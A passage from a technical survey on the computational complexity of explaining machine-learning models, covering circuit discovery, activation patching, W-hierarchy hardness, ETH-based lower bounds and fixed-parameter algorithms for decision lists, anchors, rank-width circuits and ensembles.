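We derive the following construction, assuming that all weights and biases are integers with absolute value at most n^c, for some constant c. The machine first runs the whole network on the given input, records the output, and stores the weights and biases in tables. It then guesses u neurons, checks that they include all the input and output neurons, runs the circuit they form, and compares its output with the recorded one. Running the circuit needs few look-ups because there are fewer than u² weights among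 u neurons.

The numbers could still grow too large for the machine to store in one place, because each layer can multiply a value by roughly n^c, so a value may reach about n^(cu) after u layers. Majdoddin solves the same difficulty in the problem of choosing k numbers that add up to a target, where the numbers may be as large as n^f(k), by splitting each number into digits in base n. The same method works here because the number of digits in each value depends only on u and c. The machine cannot multiply in a single step, but it can prepare a table of all n² products of two digits before it starts guessing. The number of steps needed to run the circuit then depends only on u and c.

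The local circuit problem with weights of this size is therefore in W[1]. The clique network has weights of 0 and 1 and small biases, so the restricted problem is also W[1]-hard, which makes it W[1]-complete. The same is true of the global problem when input neurons count towards u. There are then fewer than 2^u possible inputs, so the machine can record the network's output on each one beforehand and run the guessed circuit on each one at the end.

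The network's depth makes no difference, since u neurons occupy at most u layers. If the weights have far more digits, the machine may not have time to read even one weight after guessing, and the argument no longer applies.

### Altering neurons inside a running network

Researchers often study a network by changing a few neurons and watching the output, rather than by running a few neurons alone. Adolfi and colleagues analyse four versions of this method.

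*Activation patching* runs the network on an input x but overwrites some neurons with the values they take on another input y. If the output becomes the one for y, the patched neurons are enough to account for the difference in output. *Ablation* removes neurons to change the output, and *clamping* holds neurons at a fixed value to do the same. A *necessary circuit* is a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit, so removing it breaks them all. In each case, the question is whether at most k neurons are enough.

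The hardness proof for patching reduces from Dominating Set. It takes the earlier network, which has one AND neuron and one NOT neuron per vertex, and inserts a layer of vertex neurons that copy the inputs. For a graph with |V| vertices, the resulting network has 4|V| + 1 neurons. On the all-ones input x, every AND neuron is active, every NOT neuron outputs 0, and the network outputs 0. On the all-zeros input y, the network outputs 1.

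Patching a vertex neuron sets it to 0, which has the same effect as fixing that input at 0 in the input-subset problem. Patching only vertex neurons therefore changes the output to 1 exactly when their vertices form a dominating set. The limit k is the same in both problems, so patching is W[2]-hard in k.

The published proof covers only patches of this kind. A search could also patch an AND or NOT neuron, but this gains nothing, because such a patch settles the check for one vertex, and patching that vertex's own neuron settles the same check and perhaps others. The proof also works only if neurons downstream of a patch recompute their values. One could read the paper's formal definition as keeping them frozen at their values for x, in which case patching a vertex neuron would have no effect.

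Adolfi and colleagues say that the largest bias stays small in this proof, but the biases of the AND neurons grow with the graph. A derivation avoids this growth by using the more compact dominating-set network from the section on input subsets. It adds a layer of neurons that copy the inputs, and sets x to all zeros and y to all ones. Patching k copies to 1 then changes the output exactly when the corresponding vertices dominate the graph. All weights are 0, 1 or −1, and no bias exceeds 1.

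| Task | What the k neurons must do | Reduced from | Checking one candidate | Hardness in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | give the output for y when patched into a run on x | Dominating Set | one run | W[2]-hard |
| Ablation | change the output when removed | Clique, Dominating Set | one run | W[2]-hard* |
| Clamping | change the output when held at a given value | Clique, Dominating Set | one run | W[2]-hard* |
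| Necessary circuit | meet every sufficient circuit | Hitting Set | rule out every sufficient circuit that avoids them | W[2]-hard* |

The rows describe the local versions. For the entries with an asterisk, the paper claims only that a fixed-parameter algorithm would imply FPT = W[1]. But its reductions from Dominating Set and Hitting Set leave k unchanged, so they also prove W[2]-hardness. Clamping is W[1]-hard even with a single hidden layer.

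The last row needs two small corrections. The necessary circuit must be restricted to hidden neurons, as the proof assumes, because every sufficient circuit contains the input and output neurons and the question would otherwise be trivial. For the proof to work, the neurons that represent the sets also need a bias of −(|c| − 1), where |c| is the number of elements in the set. The appendix gives them a bias of −|c|, which prevents them from ever becoming active.

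A network is *k-robust* on an input if removing any k or fewer neurons leaves its output unchanged. This property matters for reliability, and confirming it is as hard as confirming that no ablation of k or fewer neurons changes the output, because the two are equivalent.

The global versions require the same effect on every input. For ablation, clamping and necessary circuits, Adolfi and colleagues make the network ignore its input, so that checking one input covers them all. They do this for patching too, but there it erases the difference between x and y, so patching changes nothing. The unmodified network is enough to prove the global result, because if the patched neurons give output 1 when x is all ones, they give it for every other x.

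### Weft, and a class above the numbered ones

The patching and input-subset problems can be harder than W[2], because a deep network may do a long computation after the choice of components or inputs. The W classes differ in *weft*, which *Confronting Intractability via Parameters* (2011) defines as the largest number of large gates on any path from an input to the output of a logic circuit. A gate is large if it has more inputs than a fixed bound, which *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) sets at two. W[t] allows circuits of weft t and bounded depth, and W[P] drops both limits.

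The question behind these classes is whether a circuit outputs 1 for some input with exactly k ones. Take a monotone circuit, with AND and OR gates but no NOT gates, that outputs 1 on the all-ones input. By the one-run test for monotone models, k features are sufficient for that output exactly when the circuit also outputs 1 on the input with ones in only those k places. Finding a sufficient subset of size k is therefore the same problem as finding an input with k ones that satisfies the circuit.

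This problem is W[P]-complete even without NOT gates. The reduction from circuits with NOT gates first moves those gates down to the inputs, which at most roughly doubles the circuit's size. It then replaces the n inputs with a grid of k rows and n columns, where a 1 in row i and column j means that the i-th chosen input is input j. An OR over each row requires at least one 1, and since only k ones are available, each row has exactly one. "Input j is 0" then means that every row has its 1 in some other column, which is an AND of ORs. More AND and OR gates can require the chosen column to increase from row to row, so that no input is chosen twice.

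An MLP can compute any such circuit, so finding a small sufficient subset is W[P]-hard for monotone MLPs of unlimited depth. The problem is also in W[P], because running the network once is enough to check a candidate subset. It is therefore W[P]-complete for these networks, which tightens the earlier bounds of "W[2]-hard, in XP".

Patching in networks of unlimited depth is also W[P]-complete, by a further derivation. In the construction, a first layer of neurons copies the inputs and feeds k + 1 separate copies of a monotone circuit. The output neuron returns 1 only if all k + 1 circuits do. With x all zeros and y all ones, patching k neurons in the first layer sets k of each circuit's inputs to 1. Patching neurons inside the circuits doesn't help, because k patches leave at least one circuit untouched, and that circuit outputs 1 only if the patches in the first layer satisfy it. Finding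 a circuit that runs alone, by contrast, stays in W[1] when the weights are polynomially bounded.

*Approximating the MaxCover Problem with Bounded Frequencies in FPT Time* (2013) cites results by Cesati on a Turing machine that can make guesses. Deciding whether the machine can accept within k steps is W[1]-complete, and deciding whether it can accept within m steps, at most k of them guesses, is W[P]-complete. Bottesch (2017), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, shows that the class becomes exactly W[P] if the W[1] machine can also make restricted queries to a fixed-parameter tractable problem during its short final phase. Running a whole network after altering a few of its neurons is one such tractable problem, but it takes too long for a W[1] machine to do itself in its final phase.

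The higher class, W[P], also makes the evidence of hardness somewhat safer. Bottesch notes that FPT ≠ W[1] implies FPT ≠ W[P], which in turn implies P ≠ NP, and no one has proved either converse. A fixed-parameter algorithm for patching in deep networks would therefore refute FPT ≠ W[P], which is a weaker conjecture than the FPT ≠ W[1] that such an algorithm for circuits would refute.

### Does depth make a network harder to explain?

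A neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which is closer to taking a vote than to computing AND or OR. Barceló and colleagues therefore measure depth with the W(Maj) hierarchy, which is defined like the W hierarchy but uses only majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. According to *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (2014), the two hierarchies agree at the first level. From the second level on, W[t] is contained in its majority version, but whether the reverse holds is an open question.

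The theorem by Barceló and colleagues is about the smallest edit, not sufficient subsets. It concerns the problem of deciding whether flipping at most k inputs can change the output. They prove that, for networks with 3t + 3 layers, this problem is hard for level t of the majority hierarchy and contained in level 3t + 7. The number of digits in each weight and bias must be at most logarithmic in the number of neurons, the same kind of bound as in the derivation for circuits.

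The two levels are far apart, so the theorem separates only networks of very different depth. With t = 1, the problem for 6 layers is in level 10, and with t = 11, the problem for 36 layers is hard for level 11. If the levels of the hierarchy are all different, the smallest edit is therefore harder to find for 36 layers than for 6. In general, the comparison is between 3t + 3 and 9t + 27 layers. It does not show that the problem is harder for 7 layers than for 6. It also depends on the conjecture that the levels are different, and this hierarchy is less well understood than the W classes.

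For monotone models, we can still derive a connection to sufficient subsets. Suppose a monotone model outputs 0 on all zeros and 1 on all ones. Flipping k features of the all-zero input changes the output exactly when the same k features are sufficient for the all-ones input. Majority gates are monotone, so the problem that defines each level of the majority hierarchy is a sufficient-subset problem. The lower bound for sufficient subsets in monotone networks therefore rises with depth too. For networks in general, one hidden layer already makes the problem para-coNP-hard.

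### How large must the exponent be?

Brute force tries about n^k subsets. W[1]-hardness suggests that the exponent of n must depend on k, but it would still allow an algorithm that takes n^√k steps. For n = 1000 and k = 100, that would be 10^30 steps, while brute force would try about 6 × 10^139 subsets. *What's next?*, a survey of directions for parameterized complexity, calls the search for the best possible running times the "optimality program".

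Ruling out such algorithms requires a stronger assumption. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane's *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH) is the assumption that, for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in about 2^(cn) steps. 3SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses have at most three variables. Bottesch notes that ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1] and warns that ETH is much stronger than P ≠ NP. A standard lemma lets us restate ETH with the number of clauses, m, in place of n.

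The usual argument from ETH to Clique divides the m clauses of a 3-SAT formula into k groups. Each group gets one vertex for every assignment to its variables that satisfies all its clauses. A group has m/k clauses and at most 3m/k variables, so it has at most 8^(m/k) vertices. An edge joins two vertices from different groups if their assignments agree on the variables they share. The graph has a clique of k vertices exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

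Suppose an algorithm could find a k-clique among N vertices in f(k) · N^√k steps. Here N is at most k · 8^(m/k), so N^√k is at most a constant times 2^(3m/√k) for any fixed k. Choosing k large enough makes 3/√k smaller than any given c, which contradicts ETH. The same argument rules out every exponent that grows more slowly than k, so under ETH the exponent for Clique must grow at least linearly in k.

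### Brute force for input subsets

The clique network with vertices as inputs keeps k unchanged, and its size is polynomial in the size of the graph, so the lower bound for clique also applies here. Under ETH, no algorithm finds a sufficient subset of at most k features in f(k) · n^g(k) steps if g grows more slowly than k. This holds even for monotone networks with one hidden layer.

That still leaves room for a smaller multiple of k in the exponent, and Majdoddin cites an algorithm for Clique that takes about n^(0.793k) steps. Such algorithms treat cliques of about k/3 vertices as single points and use fast matrix multiplication to look for three that together form a clique of k vertices. The gain appears only for large graphs. With n = 1000 and k = 10, the formula gives about 6 × 10^23 steps, which is more than the 2.6 × 10^23 sets that brute force would try. With a million vertices, it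 gives 4 × 10^47 steps compared with 3 × 10^53 sets.

Dominating Set does not seem to allow even this much. Majdoddin reports that no algorithm of this kind exists for it unless satisfiability for formulas with clauses of any length can be solved in 2^(δn) steps for some δ < 1, which is an important open problem. The compact dominating-set network has one feature per vertex and leaves k unchanged, so if no such satisfiability algorithm exists, trying all subsets of k features is close to the best possible worst-case method for finding sufficient subsets, apart from factors that do not multiply k in the exponent. This last step is a derivation, and it shows a practical difference between W[1] and W[2].

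### Closing the gap for circuits

The bound from the original clique network is much weaker for circuits, because a clique of k vertices becomes a circuit of k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. The circuit size u is therefore about k²/2, so ETH rules out only exponents that grow more slowly than √u, while brute force has an exponent of about u. For k = 10, the circuit has 57 neurons, but the lower bound on the exponent is proportional only to 10.

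Most of those 57 neurons represent edges. No published reduction that avoids them seems to exist for this problem, but the following derivation gives one. It stores the edges in the weights, which do not count towards the size of the circuit. The network has four layers:

- **Input.** One neuron, set to 1.
- **First vertex layer.** One neuron for each vertex, with bias 0, which receives the input with weight 1.
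- **Second vertex layer.** One neuron for each vertex, with bias 0. It receives its own vertex's neuron in the first layer with weight k + 1, and the neurons of adjacent vertices with weight 1.
- **Output.** One neuron with bias −(2k² − 1), which receives the whole second vertex layer with weight 1.

The circuit may have at most u = 2k + 2 neurons. The output is 1 only if the second vertex layer contributes at least 2k². If that layer contributes less than 2k² even in the whole network, the graph has no clique of k vertices, and the reduction can return a fixed problem whose answer is "no".

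Suppose a circuit keeps a set S of vertices in the first layer and a set T in the second. Together they have at most 2k members. Each vertex in both sets contributes k + 1, and each adjacent pair with one vertex in S and the other in T contributes 1.

If S and T share k vertices, they must be the same set. The shared vertices contribute k(k + 1). Each edge inside the set counts twice, once in each direction, so the edges contribute at most k(k − 1). The total is at most 2k², with equality exactly when the k vertices form a clique.

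If S and T share only t ≤ k − 1 vertices, the total is at most (k + 1)t + |S||T| − t, because a vertex is not adjacent to itself. This equals kt + |S||T|, which is at most k(k − 1) + k² = 2k² − k, so the circuit outputs 0.

In the four-vertex graph used earlier, with edges 12, 13, 23 and 34 and k = 3, the second vertex layer must contribute at least 18:

| First layer | Second layer | Contribution of the second layer | Output |
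|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 16 + 8 = 24 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 12 + 6 = 18 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 12 + 4 = 16 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 0 |

A clique of ten vertices now corresponds to a circuit of 22 neurons instead of 57. Because u is 2k + 2, an algorithm that finds circuits with an exponent growing more slowly than u would solve Clique with an exponent growing more slowly than k. ETH rules this out, so under ETH the exponent for local circuits must grow linearly in u, as it does for brute force. The same holds for global circuits, because the network and all its circuits output 0 on input 0.

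The largest weight is k + 1 and the largest bias is 2k² − 1 in absolute value, so all twelve parameters from the original proof remain bounded in terms of k. The constant in front of u in the exponent remains open. Clique has an algorithm with exponent 0.793k, which is about 0.4u here, so this reduction cannot rule out a circuit search with that exponent, which is well below that of brute force.

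## What must be bounded besides size to make the search feasible?

Brute force takes about n^k steps because each of its k choices has about n options. Most useful algorithms for small explanations rely on a second bound that leaves only a few options for each choice. The Vertex Cover algorithm works this way, since each edge has only two ends to choose from. Other algorithms work because the whole network is small, or because its parts are connected in a simple pattern.

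### Bounds on the whole network

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the search becomes feasible when the total number of neurons, N, is bounded. Their algorithm for local circuits tries all 2^N sets of neurons and runs each once. For global circuits, it runs each set on every possible input, and N also limits the number of inputs. Bounding depth and width together works too, since N is at most the depth times the width. Bounds on depth, weights and biases alone do not help, as the clique network showed.

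For sufficient subsets, bounding the number of input features, n, is enough. Each feature is either fixed, free with value 0 or free with value 1, so there are 3^n cases to check, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features and 7 × 10^23 for 50. Bounding the network's width also bounds n, because the inputs form one of the layers, so it works too.

These results hold for any size limit, so we learn little from them about small explanations. They show only that a small network has few parts to try.

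The circuit size u can take the place of the bound on depth. A circuit of u neurons occupies at most u layers. If the network has more layers than that, the circuit leaves at least one layer empty, and nothing before the last empty layer can affect the output. The neurons that matter are therefore all in the last u layers, which contain at most u · w neurons, where w is the width. This makes the local circuit problem fixed-parameter tractable in u and w together. But the search is still brute force on a smaller network. For w = 100 and u = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten neurons from 1,000.

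### Changing the answer of a decision list

A more informative algorithm finds the smallest set of features that one could change to alter the answer of a decision list. Ordyniak and colleagues describe it in their 2025 analysis. Take this list, constructed here for illustration:

1. If x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0, answer 0.
2. If x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0, answer 0.
3. If x₁ = 1, answer 1.
4. Otherwise, answer 0.

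The example to be explained is (0, 0, 0, 0). Rule 1 applies to it, so the answer is 0. Only rule 3 gives the answer 1, so to change the answer, rule 3 must become the first rule that applies. The algorithm first sets x₁ to 1, as rule 3 requires. It then looks for an earlier rule that still applies and tries each way of making it no longer apply.

| Features changed | Resulting example | Earlier rule that applies | Features to try next |
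|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | rule 1 | x₂ or x₃ |
| x₁, x₂ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | none | none, the answer is now 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | rule 2 | x₄ |
| x₁, x₃, x₄ | (1, 0, 1, 1) | none | none, the answer is now 1 |

The smallest change is therefore {x₁, x₂}. In the third row, rule 2 mentions both x₃ and x₄, but the algorithm tries only x₄, because changing x₃ back would undo the choice that broke rule 1. It also never changes a feature that the target rule mentions, since that would stop the target rule from applying. If no feature is left to try, the branch is a dead end.

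The search does not miss a solution when one exists. Suppose some solution includes all the features changed so far, and an earlier rule still applies. The solution has to stop that rule from applying, so it must change at least one more of the features in the rule's conditions. The search tries each of these features in turn, so at least one of its choices is correct.

Without a bound on rule length, a rule might have a hundred conditions and so offer a hundred ways to break it. If no rule has more than a conditions, each step has at most a branches. Each step also adds a feature to the set, so the search stops after at most k steps. The total time is proportional to a^k · ‖M‖², where ‖M‖ is the size of the list. (The published proof gives the depth of the branching as at most a, but the limit is k, as the stated running time requires.)

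For rules with at most three conditions and k = 10, there are 3^10 = 59,049 branches. With a list of size 1,000, the formula gives about 6 × 10^10 steps, which take about a minute at a billion steps per second. At the same speed, trying every set of up to ten features out of 100, with 1,000 steps for each set, would take more than seven months.

The algorithm extends to several lists that vote. It first guesses which rule will apply in each list, keeps only the guesses in which the majority answer changes, and then searches as before. With s lists of at most m rules each, this multiplies the number of searches by m^s. The table shows which bounds Ordyniak and colleagues prove to be enough:

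| Bounded quantities | Finding a smallest change |
|---|---|
| One list: k | W[2]-hard |
| One list: rule length | NP-hard, even with three conditions per rule |
| One list: k and rule length | fixed-parameter tractable |
| A fixed number of lists: k and rule length | fixed-parameter tractable |
| Several lists: k, rule length and number of lists | W[1]-hard |
| Several lists: k, rule length and rules per list | W[1]-hard |
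| Several lists: number of lists and rules per list | fixed-parameter tractable for any k |

The fourth and fifth rows differ because m^s is polynomial for a fixed number of lists, but s is in the exponent if the number of lists can vary. (For the fourth row, the paper's corollary names the number of rules per list instead of rule length, but its running time and its results table both call for rule length.)

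Short rules do not make sufficient subsets easy to find, because checking one is coNP-hard even with three conditions per rule.

### Hitting Set with small sets

The same kind of branching solves Hitting Set when every set is small. The algorithm picks a set it has not yet hit and tries adding each of that set's elements to the solution. If no set has more than d elements, there are at most d^k branches. Vertex Cover is the case d = 2.

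This gives a fast way to find small anchors, the sets of features that hold against a table of past decisions. In their 2023 paper on anchors, Ordyniak and colleagues use as a second parameter the largest number of features on which any example with a different label differs from the one being explained. In the earlier table of loan applicants, that number is 2. Applicant 1 differs from applicant 0 in income and home, so the search begins with one of those:

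- **Income first.** Applicant 3 still matches, and differs in age and home. Adding age gives an anchor. Adding home leaves applicant 4, so this branch fails if k = 2.
- **Home first.** Applicant 2 still matches, and differs in income and job. Adding job gives an anchor. Adding income fails as before.

The four branches find both anchors of size two, {income, age} and {home, job}. The search can also account for an anchor's coverage. Adding a feature never increases coverage, so the search only needs to list the subset-minimal anchors and compute the coverage of each.

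With 100 features, k = 10 and at most five differences per example, the search has about 10 million branches, compared with 1.7 × 10^13 sets of ten features. According to Ordyniak and colleagues, earlier work observed that the largest difference between two examples tends to be surprisingly small in real data. Their measure is never larger, because it compares the other examples only with the one being explained. But k must also be small, because the problem is NP-hard even when no example differs from the one being explained in more than two features, as one would expect from Vertex Cover.

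For decision trees, the earlier translation into Hitting Set gives one set for each leaf with the opposite answer. If none of these sets has more than d features, the branching algorithm finds a sufficient subset of k features with at most d^k branches. (This is a derivation.)

### Branching with a SAT solver

The method also extends to neural networks in general, provided that a SAT solver can do the checking. The solver checks whether the features fixed so far are sufficient. If they are not, it returns a setting of the free features that changes the output. The algorithm then goes through the features changed by that setting one at a time, dropping each one if the solver finds that the rest can still change the output. The remaining features form a subset-minimal contrastive set.

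Every sufficient subset must include at least one member of each contrastive set, since otherwise changing the features in that set could change the output while the subset stayed fixed. The algorithm therefore finds a contrastive set that the current subset misses, branches on which member to add, and repeats until the subset is sufficient or has k features. If no subset-minimal contrastive set has more than c features, there are at most c^k branches, each with at most about n solver calls per step. Since k no longer appears in the exponent of n, the problem is in FPT^NP with k and c as parameters.

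In the compact dominating-set network, each subset-minimal contrastive set for the all-ones input consists of a vertex and its neighbours. If no vertex has more than three neighbours, c is at most 4, and a search for ten features has about a million branches. Contrastive sets can be much larger in the clique network with vertices as inputs, because changing its output requires switching off enough vertices to leave fewer than k(k−1)/2 edges, which can be a great many in a large graph.

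### Circuits whose neurons have few incoming connections

For local circuits, the corresponding bound is on the number of connections into each neuron. If no neuron receives more than D connections with nonzero weight and the network has one output neuron, the local circuit problem is fixed-parameter tractable in u and D together, as the following derivation shows.

In a circuit, a neuron can affect the output only through a chain of kept neurons that leads to the output neuron. Deleting hidden neurons without such a chain makes the circuit smaller and leaves its output unchanged. The search can therefore work backwards from the output neuron. It marks each neuron that feeds the output neuron "keep" or "leave out", then does the same for the neurons that feed each kept neuron. At the end it adds any input neurons it has not reached, because the definition requires them. If the circuit is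 within the limit, the search runs it once.

Each circuit corresponds to a record of at most D · u marks, of which at most u − 1 are "keep". There are at most (eD)^u such records, where e is about 2.718. This bound does not include n, the number of neurons in the network.

In the clique network, only the output neuron exceeds the bound. It receives a connection from every edge neuron, while no other neuron receives more than two. For the graph with 20,000 edges, finding a clique of ten vertices means choosing 45 of the output neuron's 20,000 incoming connections.

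Adding up the edge neurons in pairs, then adding up the results in pairs, and so on, ensures that no neuron receives more than two connections, but it does not repair the reduction. For 20,000 edges this takes 15 levels of addition. The circuit must keep all the neurons on the route from each chosen edge to the output, and these count towards u. The circuit size therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of edges, so this is no longer a parameterized reduction.

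The same change does work for input subsets, because k counts only features and so the extra neurons do not increase it. Finding a small sufficient subset is therefore W[1]-hard even for monotone networks in which no neuron receives more than two connections.

The bound for circuits is useful only if D is very small:

| Circuit size u | D = 4 | D = 16 | D = 1,000 | All sets of u out of 100,000 neurons |
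|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 × 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 2.2 × 10^34 | 2.8 × 10^43 |
| 20 | 5.3 × 10^20 | 5.9 × 10^32 | 4.9 × 10^68 | 4.1 × 10^81 |

At a billion circuits checked per second, the search for a circuit of ten neurons takes 23 seconds with D = 4 and about nine months with D = 16. For 20 neurons and D = 4, it takes 17,000 years. In a fully connected network, D is the width of the widest layer that feeds another, so one such layer of 1,000 neurons makes the search infeasible.

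Training a network so that nearly all its weights are zero could bring D down to a usable size, but a low average number of connections per neuron is not enough, because the guarantee depends on the most heavily connected neuron. In the clique network, a single output neuron with many connections makes the problem hard.

### Circuits with a simple pattern of connections

Ordyniak and colleagues also prove a theorem about Boolean circuits that uses rank-width, a measure of how simply the gates are connected. Explanation size is not a parameter in this theorem.

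A graph has small rank-width if it can be split into two parts, and each part split again until only single vertices are left, so that at every split the vertices on one side fall into a few types. Vertices of the same type have exactly the same neighbours on the other side. An algorithm can then combine results for the parts while keeping track of types instead of individual vertices. Graphs that closely resemble trees have small rank-width. So does a graph in which every vertex is joined to every other, because all the vertices on one side of a split have the same neighbours on the other.

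The theorem covers minimum sufficient subsets, smallest changes and the global versions of both. All four problems are fixed-parameter tractable in the circuit's rank-width, provided that the circuit has at most a constant number of majority gates. (Here a majority gate may have any threshold, not only half of its inputs.)

The proof describes an explanation in a logical language that can refer to sets of gates. It represents a run of the circuit by the set A of gates that output 1. A set A represents a possible run if every AND gate is in A exactly when all the gates feeding it are, every OR gate is in A exactly when at least one of the gates feeding it is, and every NOT gate is in A exactly when its input is not. A set S of features is sufficient if the output gate has the same value in every possible run that agrees with the example on S.

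This description has the same length for a circuit of ten gates as for one of a million. Ordyniak and colleagues combine it with a theorem by Bergougnoux and colleagues, which gives an algorithm for finding the smallest set that fits such a description. The algorithm is fixed-parameter tractable in the rank-width and the length of the description together, and therefore in the rank-width alone, since the length is constant. The description includes the condition "in every possible run", so the algorithm checks that condition as well as choosing the set.

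Majority gates are different because each has its own threshold and so needs a separate clause. A circuit with a thousand such gates would need a thousand extra clauses, so the length of the description would no longer be constant. The theorem therefore does not cover neural networks in general, because their neurons can behave like majority gates.

It does cover networks whose neurons compute only AND, OR and NOT. In the earlier dominating-set network for a path of five vertices, each AND neuron receives at most three neighbouring inputs. Apart from the output neuron, the network forms a long, narrow strip, and its rank-width stays below a fixed number however long the path is. The theorem therefore gives a fast algorithm for minimum sufficient subsets of such networks, although the same problem is W[2]-hard for general graphs. (The application to this network is a derivation.)

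Ordyniak and colleagues use the theorem mainly for trees and rules. A decision tree becomes a circuit of rank-width at most 3 · 2^m, where m is the number of leaves that give the less common answer. A decision list with ℓ rules becomes a circuit of rank-width at most 3 · 2^(3ℓ), and an ensemble needs only one majority gate to count the votes. All four problems are therefore fixed-parameter tractable for ensembles of a few lists with few rules each, however long the rules are. But for a single list of five rules, the bound on rank-width is 98,304, so the theorem is more useful as evidence that an efficient algorithm could exist than as a practical way to find explanations.

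For anchors, Ordyniak and colleagues prove a similar result about the graph that joins each recorded example to the features on which it differs from the explained one. Standard theorems about logical descriptions do not seem to cover this problem, because an anchor must be small and have high coverage, and these goals conflict. The paper therefore gives a separate algorithm that works up through the splits of the graph. It classifies 32 combinations of five parameters and finds that 22 are fixed-parameter tractable. Adding the required coverage as a parameter never changes the classification.

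### Few members or small members in an ensemble

When several models vote, one can limit the number of models or the size of each one. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), limiting only the size of each model does not make the search easier, whether the models are decision trees, linear models or neural networks. Limiting the number of models makes it easier for decision trees but not for linear models.

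When the parameter is the number of trees, checking a sufficient subset is no harder than confirming that a graph has no clique of a given size. This upper bound matches the earlier lower bound. Finding a smallest change is W[1]-hard, and both problems are in XP.

Finding a minimum sufficient subset is NP-hard even for one tree. For an ensemble with a fixed number of trees, however, the 2025 paper gives a method that lists all the subset-minimal contrastive sets in polynomial time. A minimum sufficient subset is a smallest set containing at least one feature from each of them, so finding it becomes a Hitting Set problem, which suits a SAT solver. For ensembles of linear models, the paper proves that finding a minimum sufficient subset is Σ₂ᵖ-hard with only five models.

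Checking sufficiency is hard for an ensemble of only two linear models, even though it is easy for one model. The proof in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* starts from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target T. The numbers 3, 5 and 6 illustrate the idea. One model answers 1 if 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ is at least T, and the other answers 1 if it is at most T. If the ensemble answers 1 only when both models do, its answer is 1 exactly when the sum equals T. For T = 9, this happens when x₁ and x₃ are 1 and x₂ is 0. For T = 10, it never happens, so the ensemble is constant and the empty set is sufficient.

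Subset Sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If the weights are small, an algorithm can go through the free features one at a time and keep a table of the pairs of sums that the two models can reach. This checks a subset in polynomial time, and the same method works for any fixed number of linear models. (This is a derivation.) Bounding the weights therefore makes explanations easier to check here, but it does not help to find small circuits.

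For trees, the same paper gives fixed-parameter algorithms for checking a subset and for finding a smallest change by bounding both the number of trees and the number of leaves per tree. The result is weaker than it may appear because these bounds again limit the whole search space. A binary tree with m leaves has only m − 1 tests, so s such trees can use at most s(m − 1) features in total.

Ordyniak and colleagues derive a result from rank-width that requires less, since only the leaves with the rarer output have to be few. A tree that tests 100 features in a row and outputs 1 only if all of them are 1 has 101 leaves, but just one leaf outputs 1. The result also covers minimum sufficient subsets, so a few large trees of this kind can be explained in fixed-parameter time, whatever the size of the explanation.

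## Does it help to accept a larger or less strictly minimal explanation?

Accepting an explanation somewhat larger than the minimum does not make the search fixed-parameter tractable, either for input subsets or for circuits. Accepting a subset-minimal explanation, which contains nothing superfluous but may not be the smallest, does help with input subsets but has not been shown to help with circuits.

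### Larger input subsets

Suppose the smallest sufficient subset has k features. A fixed-parameter approximation algorithm would find a sufficient subset of at most F(k) features in f(k) · n^c steps. F(k) might be 2k, k², or far more, but it cannot depend on n.

Yijia Chen and Bingkai Lin proved in *The Constant Inapproximability of the Parameterized Dominating Set Problem* (2019) that, unless FPT = W[1], Dominating Set has no such algorithm when F(k) is a constant multiple of k. Karthik C. S., Bundit Laekhanukar and Pasin Manurangsi proved the same for every computable function F in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Approximating Dominating Set* (2019). They also showed that, under ETH, the exponent of n must still grow at least linearly in k, so accepting a larger set does not allow an algorithm much faster than brute force.

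Both results carry over to input subsets. In the earlier dominating-set networks, the sufficient subsets are exactly the dominating sets, with one feature per vertex. An algorithm that returned a sufficient subset of F(k) features would therefore return a dominating set of F(k) vertices. Adolfi and colleagues use this to show that no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a constant factor of the minimum unless FPT = W[1]. The extension to fixed-parameter time and to every F(k) is derived here using the same construction. It applies even to monotone networks with one hidden layer.

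A bound that grows slowly with n is still possible for some models. Take a dominating-set network with 1,000 features and a sufficient subset of ten. Those ten features cover all 1,000 vertices, so at every step some feature covers at least a tenth of the vertices still uncovered. If we always add the feature that covers the most, at most 1,000 × 0.9^t vertices remain after t steps. This is below one at t = 66, so the search selects at most 66 features. With a million features and a sufficient subset of ten, the limit is 132. The same greedy method works for decision trees, where each leaf with the opposite answer gives a set of features from which at least one must be chosen.

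Another derivation shows that, for networks in general, the difficulty of checking rules out even this. Take a formula that is false when all its variables are 0, and make M copies of the network that computes it, each with its own variables. Add one feature y, and make the output 1 exactly when y is 1 and every copy of the formula is false. In the example to be explained, y is 1 and all other features are 0.

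If the formula is unsatisfiable, {y} is sufficient. If it is satisfiable, a sufficient subset must include y and at least one feature from every copy, since a copy with no fixed features could become true. With M = 10,000 copies of a formula with 100 variables, there are 1,000,001 features, and the smallest sufficient subset has either one member or at least 10,001. An algorithm that always found a sufficient subset at most 10,000 times the minimum size would therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

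Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove related results for two looser kinds of sufficiency:

- **Robust.** The free features may vary only within a limited region around the example. Coming within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the minimum is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for every ε > 0.
- **Baseline.** The free features take fixed stand-in values, such as the mask token of a language model. Coming within a factor of n^(1 − ε) is NP-hard, although a single run can check a subset.

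They also prove the second factor for probabilistic explanations. But these theorems concern polynomial time and put no limit on k, so we cannot infer from them whether a small k would help.

### Larger circuits

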